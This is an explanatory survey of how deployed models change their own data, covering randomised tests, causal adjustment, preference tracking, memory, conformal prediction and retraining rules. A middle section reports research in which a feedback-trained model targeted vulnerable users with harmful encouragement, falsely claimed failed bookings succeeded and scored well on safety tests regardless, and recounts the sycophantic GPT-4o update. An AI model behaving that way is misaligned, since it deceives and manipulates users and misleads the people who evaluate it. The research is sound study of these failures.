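Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for finding out before deployment whether predictions change outcomes. The organisation assigns predictions at random and compares the results. It can't just compare flagged with unflagged patients, because a useful model puts different kinds of patients in the two groups. For outcome rates a₀ and a₁, the number of cases needed in each group is:

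N = 3.841 × (2 × (a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²) ÷ (2 × (a₀ − a₁)²)

For rates of 40% and 20%, the formula gives 41 patients per group. At that size, an average result only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss the effect about half of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about twice as many patients. For a small effect, such as a fall from 40% to 38%, the formula gives about 4,570 per group, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires more than 9,000.

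Gower-Winter and Krempl simulated the effect of predictions in all but one of their tests. The exception used data from an online fashion shop that had randomly varied where recommended items appeared on the page. Position affected clicks on the men's recommendations, but the effect was so small that the test detected it only 52% of the time with samples of 100,000. The test can also miss advice that helps some people and harms others, since the two effects may cancel out. In medicine, random predictions are harder to justify than a holdout because they include false warnings. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that deploying a model may be inappropriate if the effect is too small to detect with an acceptable number of tests, unless another method can detect it.

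### Cluster trials

Doctors who see alerts for most of their patients may learn the pattern and start treating the held-out patients in the same way, which also weakens a holdout within one hospital. A cluster trial randomly assigns whole wards or hospitals to use the model or do without it. This limits the spread of habits between the two groups and tests whether the model, together with how staff respond to it, improves patients' health.

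A cluster trial needs more patients than a trial that randomises individuals, because patients in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 patients per ward and a typical correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, it needs about three times as many. Balcarcel and colleagues add that cluster trials can take years, during which the patients, the treatments and the model may all change. They consider trials impractical for a model that changes continuously. Running one when a hospital first introduces a model seems more realistic, and hospitals without the model could provide outcomes it hasn't affected while the trial lasts.

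### Causal adjustment

Causal adjustment uses ordinary records to estimate what the risk would be without treatment. It can correct the earlier estimate of 27% if the hospital has recorded which patients looked ill. Doctors left one in ten of the patients who looked ill untreated, so each of those untreated patients counts as ten. Each untreated patient who looked well counts as two. The weighted number of sepsis cases is 30 × 10 + 50 × 2 = 400 among 1,000 patients, which gives the correct risk of 40%.

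If nobody had recorded how the patients looked, the estimate would have stayed at 27%, and nobody could have detected the mistake from the data. If doctors had treated every patient who looked ill, there would have been no untreated ones to represent them. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment, ideally trained on data from randomised trials. They warn that the assumptions needed to train on ordinary records may not hold. Adjustment puts no patient at extra risk, but a small holdout is a valuable check on it.

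A hospital also has to judge an adjusted model differently. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that a model predicting what would happen without the system can remain stable under retraining, although it does not minimise the error on outcomes once the system is in use. In the sepsis example, such a model would keep predicting a 40% risk while only 20% of the flagged patients developed sepsis. Staff need to know that the score means the risk without early treatment, or they will conclude that the model overestimates the risk.

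### Stable signals

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), retraining can work even when a model strongly influences its data. Hardt assumes that each outcome has a part that does not depend on the model, called the stable signal, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. Retraining also includes a penalty, δ, that shrinks the predictions:

next prediction = (α × stable signal + β × current prediction) ÷ (1 + δ)

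Here α is the strength of the stable signal and β is the strength of the model's influence (this β is unrelated to the one in Perdomo and colleagues' condition). The predictions converge if the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes them converge however strong the influence is.

Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch two videos. Based on quality alone, people would watch them for 9 and 6 minutes, but the site adds 2 minutes of viewing for every predicted minute by displaying the video more prominently. Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With the penalty δ set to 4, they settle at 3 and 2 minutes, while people actually watch for 15 and 10. The predictions rank the videos correctly but are far too low. Hardt accepts this limitation, concluding that retraining preserves rankings but not absolute numbers. The method could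 therefore suit a site that ranks videos but not a hospital that compares a risk with a fixed threshold.

Even the ranking can fail when the model's influence differs from case to case, as Hardt's more general formulas allow. Suppose one group of patients has a 40% risk if untreated. Doctors treat these patients more when their predicted risk is higher, so each percentage point of predicted risk lowers their actual risk by half a point. Another group has a 30% risk that no treatment changes. Retraining without a penalty settles at predictions of 27% for the first group and 30% for the second, so the model ranks the patients who can benefit from treatment below those who can't.

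Hardt also shows how to measure a model's influence from three successive versions. In the earlier example with gradual treatment, the predictions were 40%, 32% and 33.6%. The second change is −0.2 times the first, so β is −0.2, and the stable signal is 32 + 0.2 × 40 = 40%, the correct untreated risk. This method doesn't require withholding advice, but it assumes that nothing else changed in the meantime. With 1,000 patients a year, chance alone would typically move the sepsis rate by about 1.5 points, enough to hide the second change of 1.6 points.

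The same reasoning applies to language models trained partly on text written by earlier models. The editorial published with the Mount Sinai study warned that language models collapse when trained repeatedly on their own output. In Hardt's idealised model, a steady supply of real text prevents this. If 10% of each new training set is real and the latest model wrote the rest, the first model's errors shrink by 10% each round, to about a tenth of their original size after 22 rounds.

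### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide from aai-institute, treats this as a design requirement, so developers should plan for it before launch.

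Article 15 does not specify which measures are sufficient. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article more generally. The article's wording fits the policing urn best, since skewed records send patrols back to the same area and produce more skewed records. It fits the sepsis loop less well, because that loop begins with a correct prediction and a successful treatment.

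It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if its maker retrains it once a year but keeps it fixed between updates. A regulator might instead treat each retrained version as a new product. The loop in the sepsis example arises from this kind of yearly retraining, so a developer would be wise to log treatments and check for feedback however the regulator classifies the model.

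## Following preferences that change

Advice can change what people want as well as what happens to them. An assistant that recommends restaurants, videos or treatments learns a person's preferences from their choices, ratings and remarks. When those signals change, its developers need to know why before they let it adapt to the change.

### Four reasons for a change in someone's choices

Suppose an assistant has booked steak restaurants for a user for a year, and he then picks vegetarian restaurants four times in a row.

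| Reason | Example | Evidence that would support it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change of mind | He has stopped eating meat | He keeps choosing vegetarian food for weeks, whoever he eats with | Update the profile |
| Different situation | His vegetarian sister is staying with him | His choices follow her visits | Keep the old preference and add an exception |
| Earlier misreading | He took clients to the steak restaurants and never liked them much | His employer paid for all the old bookings | Correct the profile and check other advice that relied on it |
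| Influence by the system | An update moved vegetarian restaurants to the top of the list | Users who saw the list in random order did not change | Stop counting those choices as evidence of what he wants |

After four dinners, the booking record could look the same in all four cases. The first two can be told apart over time, and asking him directly, as Low and colleagues suggest for Habermolt, can distinguish the first three. Influence is the hardest to establish because he may not have noticed it. Evidence of influence comes from comparing groups of users, so it can rarely show whether one person was influenced. The reasons also overlap, since a user who tried vegetarian food only because it topped the list may now sincerely prefer it.

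### Exponential weighting

The simplest way to follow a preference is an exponentially weighted average. After each interaction, the software computes:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × new signal

The signal might be 1 when the user picks a quiet restaurant and 0 when he picks a lively one. If w is 0.1, the latest choice makes up 10% of the estimate, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. After n more interactions, what the software had learned earlier makes up 0.9ⁿ of the estimate. That share falls to half when n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9, so the half-life is about 6.6 interactions.

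The table shows the effect of different weights for a user who picks quiet restaurants 80% of the time. On one bad day, he makes three uncharacteristic choices.

| Weight w | Half-life in interactions | Estimate after the bad day | Contrary choices in a row that take it below 50% | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 22.8 | 73% | 16 | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 58% | 5 | 9 points |
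| 0.3 | 1.9 | 27% | 2 | 17 points |

With a weight of 0.3, the software adapts to a real change after two choices, but one bad day also reverses its estimate. With 0.03, the bad day hardly affects the estimate, but the software takes 16 choices to adapt to a real change. A weight of 0.1 is a reasonable compromise here.

Measuring the half-life in interactions can mislead because people use an assistant at different rates. 6.6 interactions take about a week for someone who uses it once a day, but less than a day for someone who uses it ten times a day. Ten contrary signals on one bad day would cut the heavy user's estimate from 80% to 28%. If the software averaged each day's signals and counted the result as one signal, the estimate would fall only to 72%.

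No choice of weight can distinguish between the four reasons, because the formula uses only the signals. One remedy is to run a fast and a slow average side by side. After the bad day in the table, the fast average would be 27% and the slow one 73%. A gap that wide is a good reason to ask the user what has changed.

### General User Models

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a General User Model (GUM) that stores statements about a user in ordinary language. These can record details that a single number can't, such as that someone likes quiet restaurants except on birthdays. GUM uses a language model to produce the statements from emails, notifications or screenshots. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, for example, GUM might store that the user has an invitation, with a confidence of 1.0, and that he needs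 to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4. Each statement also has a decay score for how quickly it goes out of date, links to the observations behind it, and a written explanation.

When GUM produces a new statement, it searches for related older ones, and the language model rewrites them in light of the new evidence. Contradictory evidence lowers a statement's confidence. In one example, GUM had recorded that a user periodically viewed ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After he sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, GUM revised the statement to say that ice cream recipes regularly distracted him, and raised the confidence to 10. That is a large jump for one more observation, and a burst of unusual behaviour could presumably cause a similar one.

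Decay affects how high a statement ranks in a search. GUM multiplies its relevance by:

exp(−2 × decay score × age in days)

The paper is inconsistent about whether a high score means slow or fast decay. Its example of slow decay, "is a Ph.D. student", scores 1.0, and its example of something temporary, "is debugging a memory leak", scores 0.6. Under the formula, however, the first would keep 14% of its relevance after a day and the second 30%. Anyone who copies the design could fix this by making a high score mean fast decay throughout.

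Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people, mostly from an academic institution, each build a GUM from their last 200 emails and judge a sample of its statements. About 76% were right, including all those given the highest confidence. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and truth, was 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that could not search its older statements. This was a clear improvement, but giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.18. Most of the remaining error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much. One participant's GUM wrongly stated, with fairly high confidence, that the participant was interested in the subject of a phishing email. The test measured accuracy at one point in time, so it doesn't show how quickly GUM drops an outdated statement after a person changes.

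### Withdrawing a belief about a user

GUM keeps statements whose confidence has fallen to zero but leaves them out of search results by default. Users can also view, edit and delete statements. Rewriting a statement is riskier than hiding it, because a merged statement can replace one that was correct. Versioned revision avoids this by keeping the old wording and the reason for each change.

*Emergi-PersonaOS* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for updating an artificial character's personality, which would also suit a user profile. It separates lasting beliefs from the current state, so a passing mood changes only the state. A proposed change to a belief must cite the events behind it and specify the situations it covers. If the change passes review, it becomes a new version. The system also keeps rejected proposals in case later evidence supports them. The paper demonstrates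 the procedure on dialogue from a television character, which shows that it can run but not that it would describe real users accurately.

In the restaurant example, version 1 of the profile lists the user as liking steak. After the four vegetarian dinners, version 2 lists him as avoiding meat. He then explains that his sister was visiting. The software withdraws version 2, restores version 1 with an exception for her visits, and finds any later suggestions that relied on version 2. The four bookings stay in the record because they happened. An exponential average that stores only its current value can't be corrected this way, because it doesn't keep the four dinners separate from the other data.

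The shopping site Taobao uses a similar separation for groups of customers. In *RecGroupMemory* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model revises its advice about a group using the previous day's results. Software checks that seven recorded values, including the group's definition and measured behaviour, have not changed, and keeps the old record if they have. Compared with no memory, unrevised memory raised the number of buyers by 1.58% and revised memory raised it by 1.78%. These figures come from two experiments with separate baselines, so the difference between them does not measure the benefit of revision.

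### Systems that gain by changing what people want

A system that learns from satisfaction can raise its score by serving people better or by making them easier to satisfy. This is a form of performative prediction in which the user's wishes are what changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set the problem out formally. In the usual model of an agent, one fixed reward function R scores every action. Carroll and colleagues use a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change the state of the world s and the person together:

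T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

Here T gives the probability of each combination. A system influences someone if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. Over three steps, the scores he gives at the time add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Leaving him alone gets 0, so a system that maximizes this total converts him. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a one-way change in a person raises the long-run average score, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause it.

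Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably help. A system that planned only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it would also choose clickbait, which gets a click but later loses the user's trust. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight possible objectives. The table applies each to the original Bob and gives its main weakness.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
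|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converted | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converted, even in one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Preserves starting views, however harmful |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Left alone | Cannot aim for anything better than the natural course |
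| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Left alone | Chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

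Six of the eight objectives can protect Bob, but other cases reveal their flaws. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An assistant that followed his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would hate it by then. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, an assistant with the same objective would keep him one.

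ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight that still allows some influence. It permits an action only if no version of the person would prefer that the system had done nothing, then looks for the best permitted option. A tutor might pass this test, because a student may be glad of a lesson both before and after it. But many useful services would fail, because some possible version of the user would object.

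The mathematics alone cannot identify harmful influence, because Bob's numbers could also describe someone who hates exercise, gets pushed into it and comes to love it. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every version of the person perfectly, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice. Their examples are tiny and show only that each objective can fail. A workable compromise might be to follow current tastes for music or dinner, and to require something close to ParetoUD for health, money and politics.

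### Training on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to exploit its users. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement, and to claim that a failed ticket booking had succeeded.

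In one test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. An average over all users would hardly have shown the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, often showed no change either.

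Two remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Williams and colleagues also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced some problems, but in the booking test the model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often.

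Meta has tested the method on real users, with milder results. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would receive a heart, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They used the prediction as one of three training goals, alongside helpfulness and safety. They tried two weights for this goal in a live test with at least a million prompts per version.

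| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user had only said hello. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The 28% gain is well established, but the 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. Safety scores fell too, partly because users rarely reward a refusal, even a correct one.

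Later work found that real users also approve of some conversations that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for cases in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

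In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one wrote "it wasn't me". The classifier makes mistakes, and people who leave ratings may be unusual. Even so, the result is a strong reason to doubt that an immediate rating measures a person's lasting interests.

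### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind came from an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI completed on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, says more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

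Before launch, the update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company gave the users' positive reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, which it later said was the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up rating that the model had learned to earn.

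By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the company published no measurements of the sycophancy or of how much each change contributed to it.

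### Memory and agreement with users

OpenAI said that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect, which later experiments did find. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Stored user profiles produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more closely only when they could infer it accurately from the conversations.

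Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, examined how this happens. They wrote artificial conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked the model a related question. They counted how often the model answered correctly without the conversation but gave the user's mistaken answer with it. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial memory systems that extract short notes from a conversation and supply them later.

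| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes led to more sycophancy than the conversation they came from, probably because notes tend to record what the user said and omit the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism. Including the assistant's side in the notes, or summarising the whole conversation, also reduced sycophancy substantially.

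The right answers to the moral questions came from a broad consensus among crowd workers, and the conversations were artificial, so the rates may not hold in ordinary use. The comparison between notes and full conversations is more reliable because both started from the same text.

In a test of five models in *PersistBench* (2026), switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy, but about 30% of responses still failed. Some of those responses may have been wrongly marked as failures, because the language model that graded them could see the stored beliefs even when the answering model could not. Memory is also useful when it is accurate. In Bensal and colleagues' tests, notes from users who were right led the models to correct 72% to 87% of their wrong answers to moral questions.

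### Safeguards

The first safeguard is to store facts and preferences separately. *OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes three errors: accepting a user's false claim, confirming a memory that does not exist, and always taking the user's side in a dispute. Storing "ibuprofen is safe for this user" as a fact can lead to the first error. The profile should record it as the user's belief, with any correction beside it. A preference for tablets over injections can be stored as stated, because the user is the authority on that. The assistant must also use each entry properly. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant ignores, limits, updates or applies a memory as the situation requires.

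Showing people their stored profile lets them remove mistakes, and the sharp fall after a retraction suggests that their corrections would have a large effect. But few people look, as Habermolt's low revision rate suggests, so the software also needs to ask about entries that matter. *GUM*'s assistant has a rule for deciding when a suggestion is worth an interruption, and the same rule can decide when to ask about a possible change of preference:

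p × (benefit of a right update + cost of missing it) > (1 − p) × cost of a needless question

Here p is the chance that the preference has changed. If a needless question does 1 unit of harm, and the benefit of a needed one plus the harm it avoids adds up to 5, asking is worthwhile once p exceeds 17%. If that total is 50, as it might be for a change to someone's medical care or savings, 2% is enough. Shaikh and colleagues also limited their assistant to one suggestion a minute, because the rule doesn't account for how tiring repeated interruptions become.

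Another option is to filter what enters memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) recommends testing such filters for safety and for how much useful personalisation they preserve, since a filter that blocked everything would be safe but would leave no personalisation.

Some limits should not move however strongly a user objects. A health assistant can learn that someone dislikes alarming language and adopt a calmer tone, but it should still recommend emergency care for the same symptoms. Every answer must meet such a limit. If the limit is only one goal in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in approval can outweigh it, as hearts outweighed some helpfulness at Meta. These limits work best when ordinary software can enforce them. In the booking test, for example, the app could display the airline's own confirmation or error message, so nothing the assistant wrote could hide a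 failed booking.

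## Choosing whether to wait, recalibrate, retrain or roll back

When a model's advice gets worse, it makes sense to start with the least disruptive response that could work. Changing a model affects everyone who uses it, while changing one user's profile affects only that user. Retraining also costs money, and the new model can turn out worse than the old one.

| Response | What changes | What it cannot do |
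|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing, while staff gather more evidence | Prevent errors in the meantime |
| Move a threshold | Which cases trigger an alert or go to a person | Improve the scores |
| Recalibrate | The predicted probabilities | Rank cases much better |
| Retrain | The whole model | Work without enough recent labels |
| Roll back | The model returns to an earlier version | Help if the world changed and the last update was sound |

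*When to Retrain* (2026) describes a fraud model whose error rate climbs by 5% in an afternoon. The team could retrain at once, wait for stronger evidence or leave it until the weekly update. Most teams use rough rules for such decisions, such as retraining every night. Waiting may well be right here. If the model normally gets 2% of payments wrong and handles 10,000 in an afternoon, a 5% rise means 210 errors instead of 200, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 14.

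### Adaptive conformal inference

Suppose a hospital forecasts each day's emergency admissions and wants a range that contains the true number on 90% of days. Conformal prediction bases the range on past errors. If the forecast was within 30 patients of the truth on 90% of past days, a forecast of 200 gets a range of 170 to 230. The method works as long as new errors resemble old ones.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a correction for when they don't. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts the range after each outcome:

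α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err)

Here α is the target miss rate and α(t) is the working rate used to set the range at time t. The error term, err, is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how fast the range adapts.

With a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a working rate that starts at 0.1, one step gives:

- after a miss, 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055
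- after a hit, 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.105

After a miss, the next range is wide enough to have covered 94.5% of past errors instead of 90%, and after a hit it is slightly narrower. One miss raises the coverage percentage as much as nine hits lower it, so the percentage holds steady when one day in ten is a miss.

A large step size makes the range unstable. With γ at 0.05, three misses in a row lower the working rate from 0.1 to −0.035. Once the rate is below zero, the range includes every possible number and is useless for planning beds. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments, which means the rate falls below zero only after 23 misses in a row. However, the smaller step also makes the range slower to widen when the errors really have grown.

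They prove that after T forecasts the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most:

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) ÷ (γ × T)

where α₁ is the starting rate. In the hospital example, that is 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 days with a step size of 0.05, and 18 points with 0.005. The proof assumes nothing about how the world changes. But it covers only the long-run average, so the range could miss on most days of a bad month and still meet the guarantee over several years.

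In a replay of the 2020 US election, Gibbs and Candès predicted vote totals for about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone. Prediction ranges with a fixed miss rate fell well short of 90% coverage when the count moved into a new time zone, while adaptive conformal inference stayed close to 90% throughout. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a version that also adapts when the size of the shifts changes.

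ACI needs each outcome before the next forecast. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, work out what happens when outcomes arrive τ steps late:

α(t+τ) = α(t) + γ × (α − err)

With a delay of 14 days, the forecasts in effect split into 14 separate sequences. The range for day 15 adjusts to the result for day 1, the range for day 16 to the result for day 2, and so on. Each sequence gets a fourteenth of the corrections, which makes the bound 14 times as large. With a step size of 0.05, the bound after 1,000 days is about 27 points, compared with 1.9 without the delay.

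How much the delay matters depends on how long errors persist. If the correlation between one day's error and the next is 0.95, errors ten days apart still have a correlation of 0.60, so an old miss is a useful warning. If the daily correlation is 0.6, the ten-day correlation is only 0.006, and the old miss is almost irrelevant. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with this "memory" of the errors. In their simulations, the ratio of the two explained ACI's performance well for errors of this kind, but less well when large errors clustered together or the process switched between regimes.

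### Recalibrating or retraining on a schedule

With ACI, a range contains the true value at closer to the stated rate, but the underlying forecast does not improve. Recalibration usually keeps cases in the same order, so it can correct a model that overstates everyone's risk but not one that now ranks the wrong patients highest.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares three policies over nine years, counting each retraining as 5 units of cost and each recalibration as 1. Regular recalibration used 9 units and gave an average AUROC of 0.608, while regular retraining used 45 and gave 0.661. A policy that acted only when drift was high gave 0.641, achieving about three-fifths of regular retraining's gain over regular recalibration.

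The paper puts the cost of the drift-triggered policy at 12 units, 73% less than regular retraining, but the actions it lists, one retraining and two recalibrations, would add up to only 7. The saving is large either way. Regular recalibration was surprisingly unstable, and its average calibration error was no better than regular retraining's (0.026 against 0.025). The Toronto hospital study likewise found that updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals.

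### Three gates before retraining

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for choosing between these responses. Its method, Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR), is a state machine, meaning that the system is always in one of a set of states and fixed rules move it between them. The five states are normal service, two stages of testing a new model, and two kinds of hold during which retraining is normally forbidden.

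From normal service, RAR retrains only if three conditions, or gates, are met:

1. A drift detector such as ADWIN has signalled a change.
2. At least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels. The window starts at the estimated beginning of the drift, so the new model learns only from cases after the change.
3. The current model's accuracy is at least 5 percentage points lower than before the drift.

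For the third gate, RAR ignores the 200 cases just before the estimated start of the drift. Detectors react late, so some of those cases may already have drifted, which would make the earlier accuracy look too low and the loss of accuracy too small. On a stream with one abrupt change, leaving out the 200 cases cut the error in the estimate of earlier accuracy from 8.1 points to 0.3. On a stream where old patterns kept returning, the error was still 31 points, so the third gate was close to useless there.

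RAR sends an alert if the detector signals drift but either of the other gates fails. It also sends one if accuracy slips or the inputs look doubtful without a drift signal. The current model stays in service while staff investigate and the software monitors it more closely. If enough labels then arrive while the detector is still signalling drift, RAR checks the gates again and can retrain.

### Canary release and rollback

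Before a retrained model can replace the old one, it goes through a canary release, in which it handles a limited number of live cases. In the first stage, it receives 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels. In the second, it receives all cases until 600 have labels, while the old model runs in the background for comparison.

To become permanent, the new model must also do well on the cases where only one of the two models was right:

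z = (new model's wins − old model's wins) ÷ √(total wins), with z at least 1

With 50 such cases, a new model that wins 29 to 21 has a z of 1.13 and passes. If it wins 28 to 22, z is 0.85, so it fails and the old model returns. The test is lenient, since a new model no better than the old one would pass about 16% of the time.

A clear failure during either stage causes a rollback, followed by a hold that depends on the cause.

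| Cause of rollback | How RAR recognises it | Hold that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The new model is worse than the old one | Its accuracy is more than 3 points lower | Soft, up to 1,500 cases |
| The new model is worse than guessing | Always choosing the most common answer would be more accurate | Soft, up to 1,500 cases |
| The data are corrupted | The inputs fail quality checks several times in a row | Hard, up to 5,000 cases |

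RAR also rolls back if the labels stop arriving. During a soft hold, it can retrain early if accuracy collapses, enough labels are available and the inputs are clean. It cannot retrain early during a hard hold, but the hold ends as soon as 200 cases in a row pass the quality checks.

Sadeghian and colleagues compared using two kinds of hold with using one long hold after every rollback. Their planned test did not show which was better, because neither version was on hold when the real drift arrived. They then built a stream of 2,266 corrupted cases, followed by 500 clean cases and then a real drift. In all 30 runs, the single 5,000-case hold was still in force when the drift began, while the hard hold in the two-hold version had ended 146 cases earlier. Accuracy over the whole stream was 67.0% with two kinds of hold and 62.5% with one. They designed the stream to produce this situation, so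 the result shows that the type of hold can matter but not how often it would.

### Why corrupted data must block retraining

In the earlier ibuprofen example, a laboratory changed the code for its kidney test, and the clinic's system began treating the results as missing. Errors would rise, the detector would signal and correct labels would keep arriving, so all three gates could open and allow retraining. The retrained model would learn to work without kidney results, then give poor advice once someone repaired the feed.

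The canary might not catch this, because it compares the two models on the same corrupted inputs, and the new model may really be better on those inputs. RAR therefore needs a separate check on the inputs, which can run before labels arrive.

The check looks for values far from their usual average or spread, too many missing entries, measurements stuck at one value, and unusual jumps between consecutive cases. Suspect cases still get a prediction, but RAR keeps them out of the drift detector, where they would stay in memory and could cause false alarms even after a rollback.

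The check caught 99.9% of obvious corruption in one test, but only 0.5% of a subtler kind designed to evade it. The canary, intended as the second line of defence, triggered rollbacks after the subtle corruption began in 22 of 30 runs. Even so, RAR scored about 26,000 points lower than a policy that retrained at every drift signal, on a stream of 539,383 airline flights where each correct prediction earned one point.

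Sadeghian and colleagues give two reasons for this result. RAR trained its models on fewer labelled cases (about 1,900 instead of 2,700), and the type of decision tree it used handled flight numbers poorly. The design of the stream may be a third reason, because the corruption lasted until the end and a model that adapted to it was never tested on a repaired feed. The result is a fair criticism of RAR, but it doesn't show that retraining on a temporary fault is safe. If a new data format is permanent, the operator should either convert the data back to the old format or deliberately train a model on the new one.

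### From drift to a new model in 6,390 cases

RAR's cautious approach is slow. At the default settings, each label arrives 800 cases after its prediction, and the full cycle ends 6,390 cases after the drift starts.

| Step | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gather enough labels to retrain | 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 | 2,690 |
| First canary stage | 800 + 300 ÷ 0.2 | 2,300 |
| Second canary stage | 800 + 600 | 1,400 |
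| Total | | 6,390 |

The two canary stages account for 3,700 of these cases. The total would be higher if the detector took more than 2,690 cases to signal.

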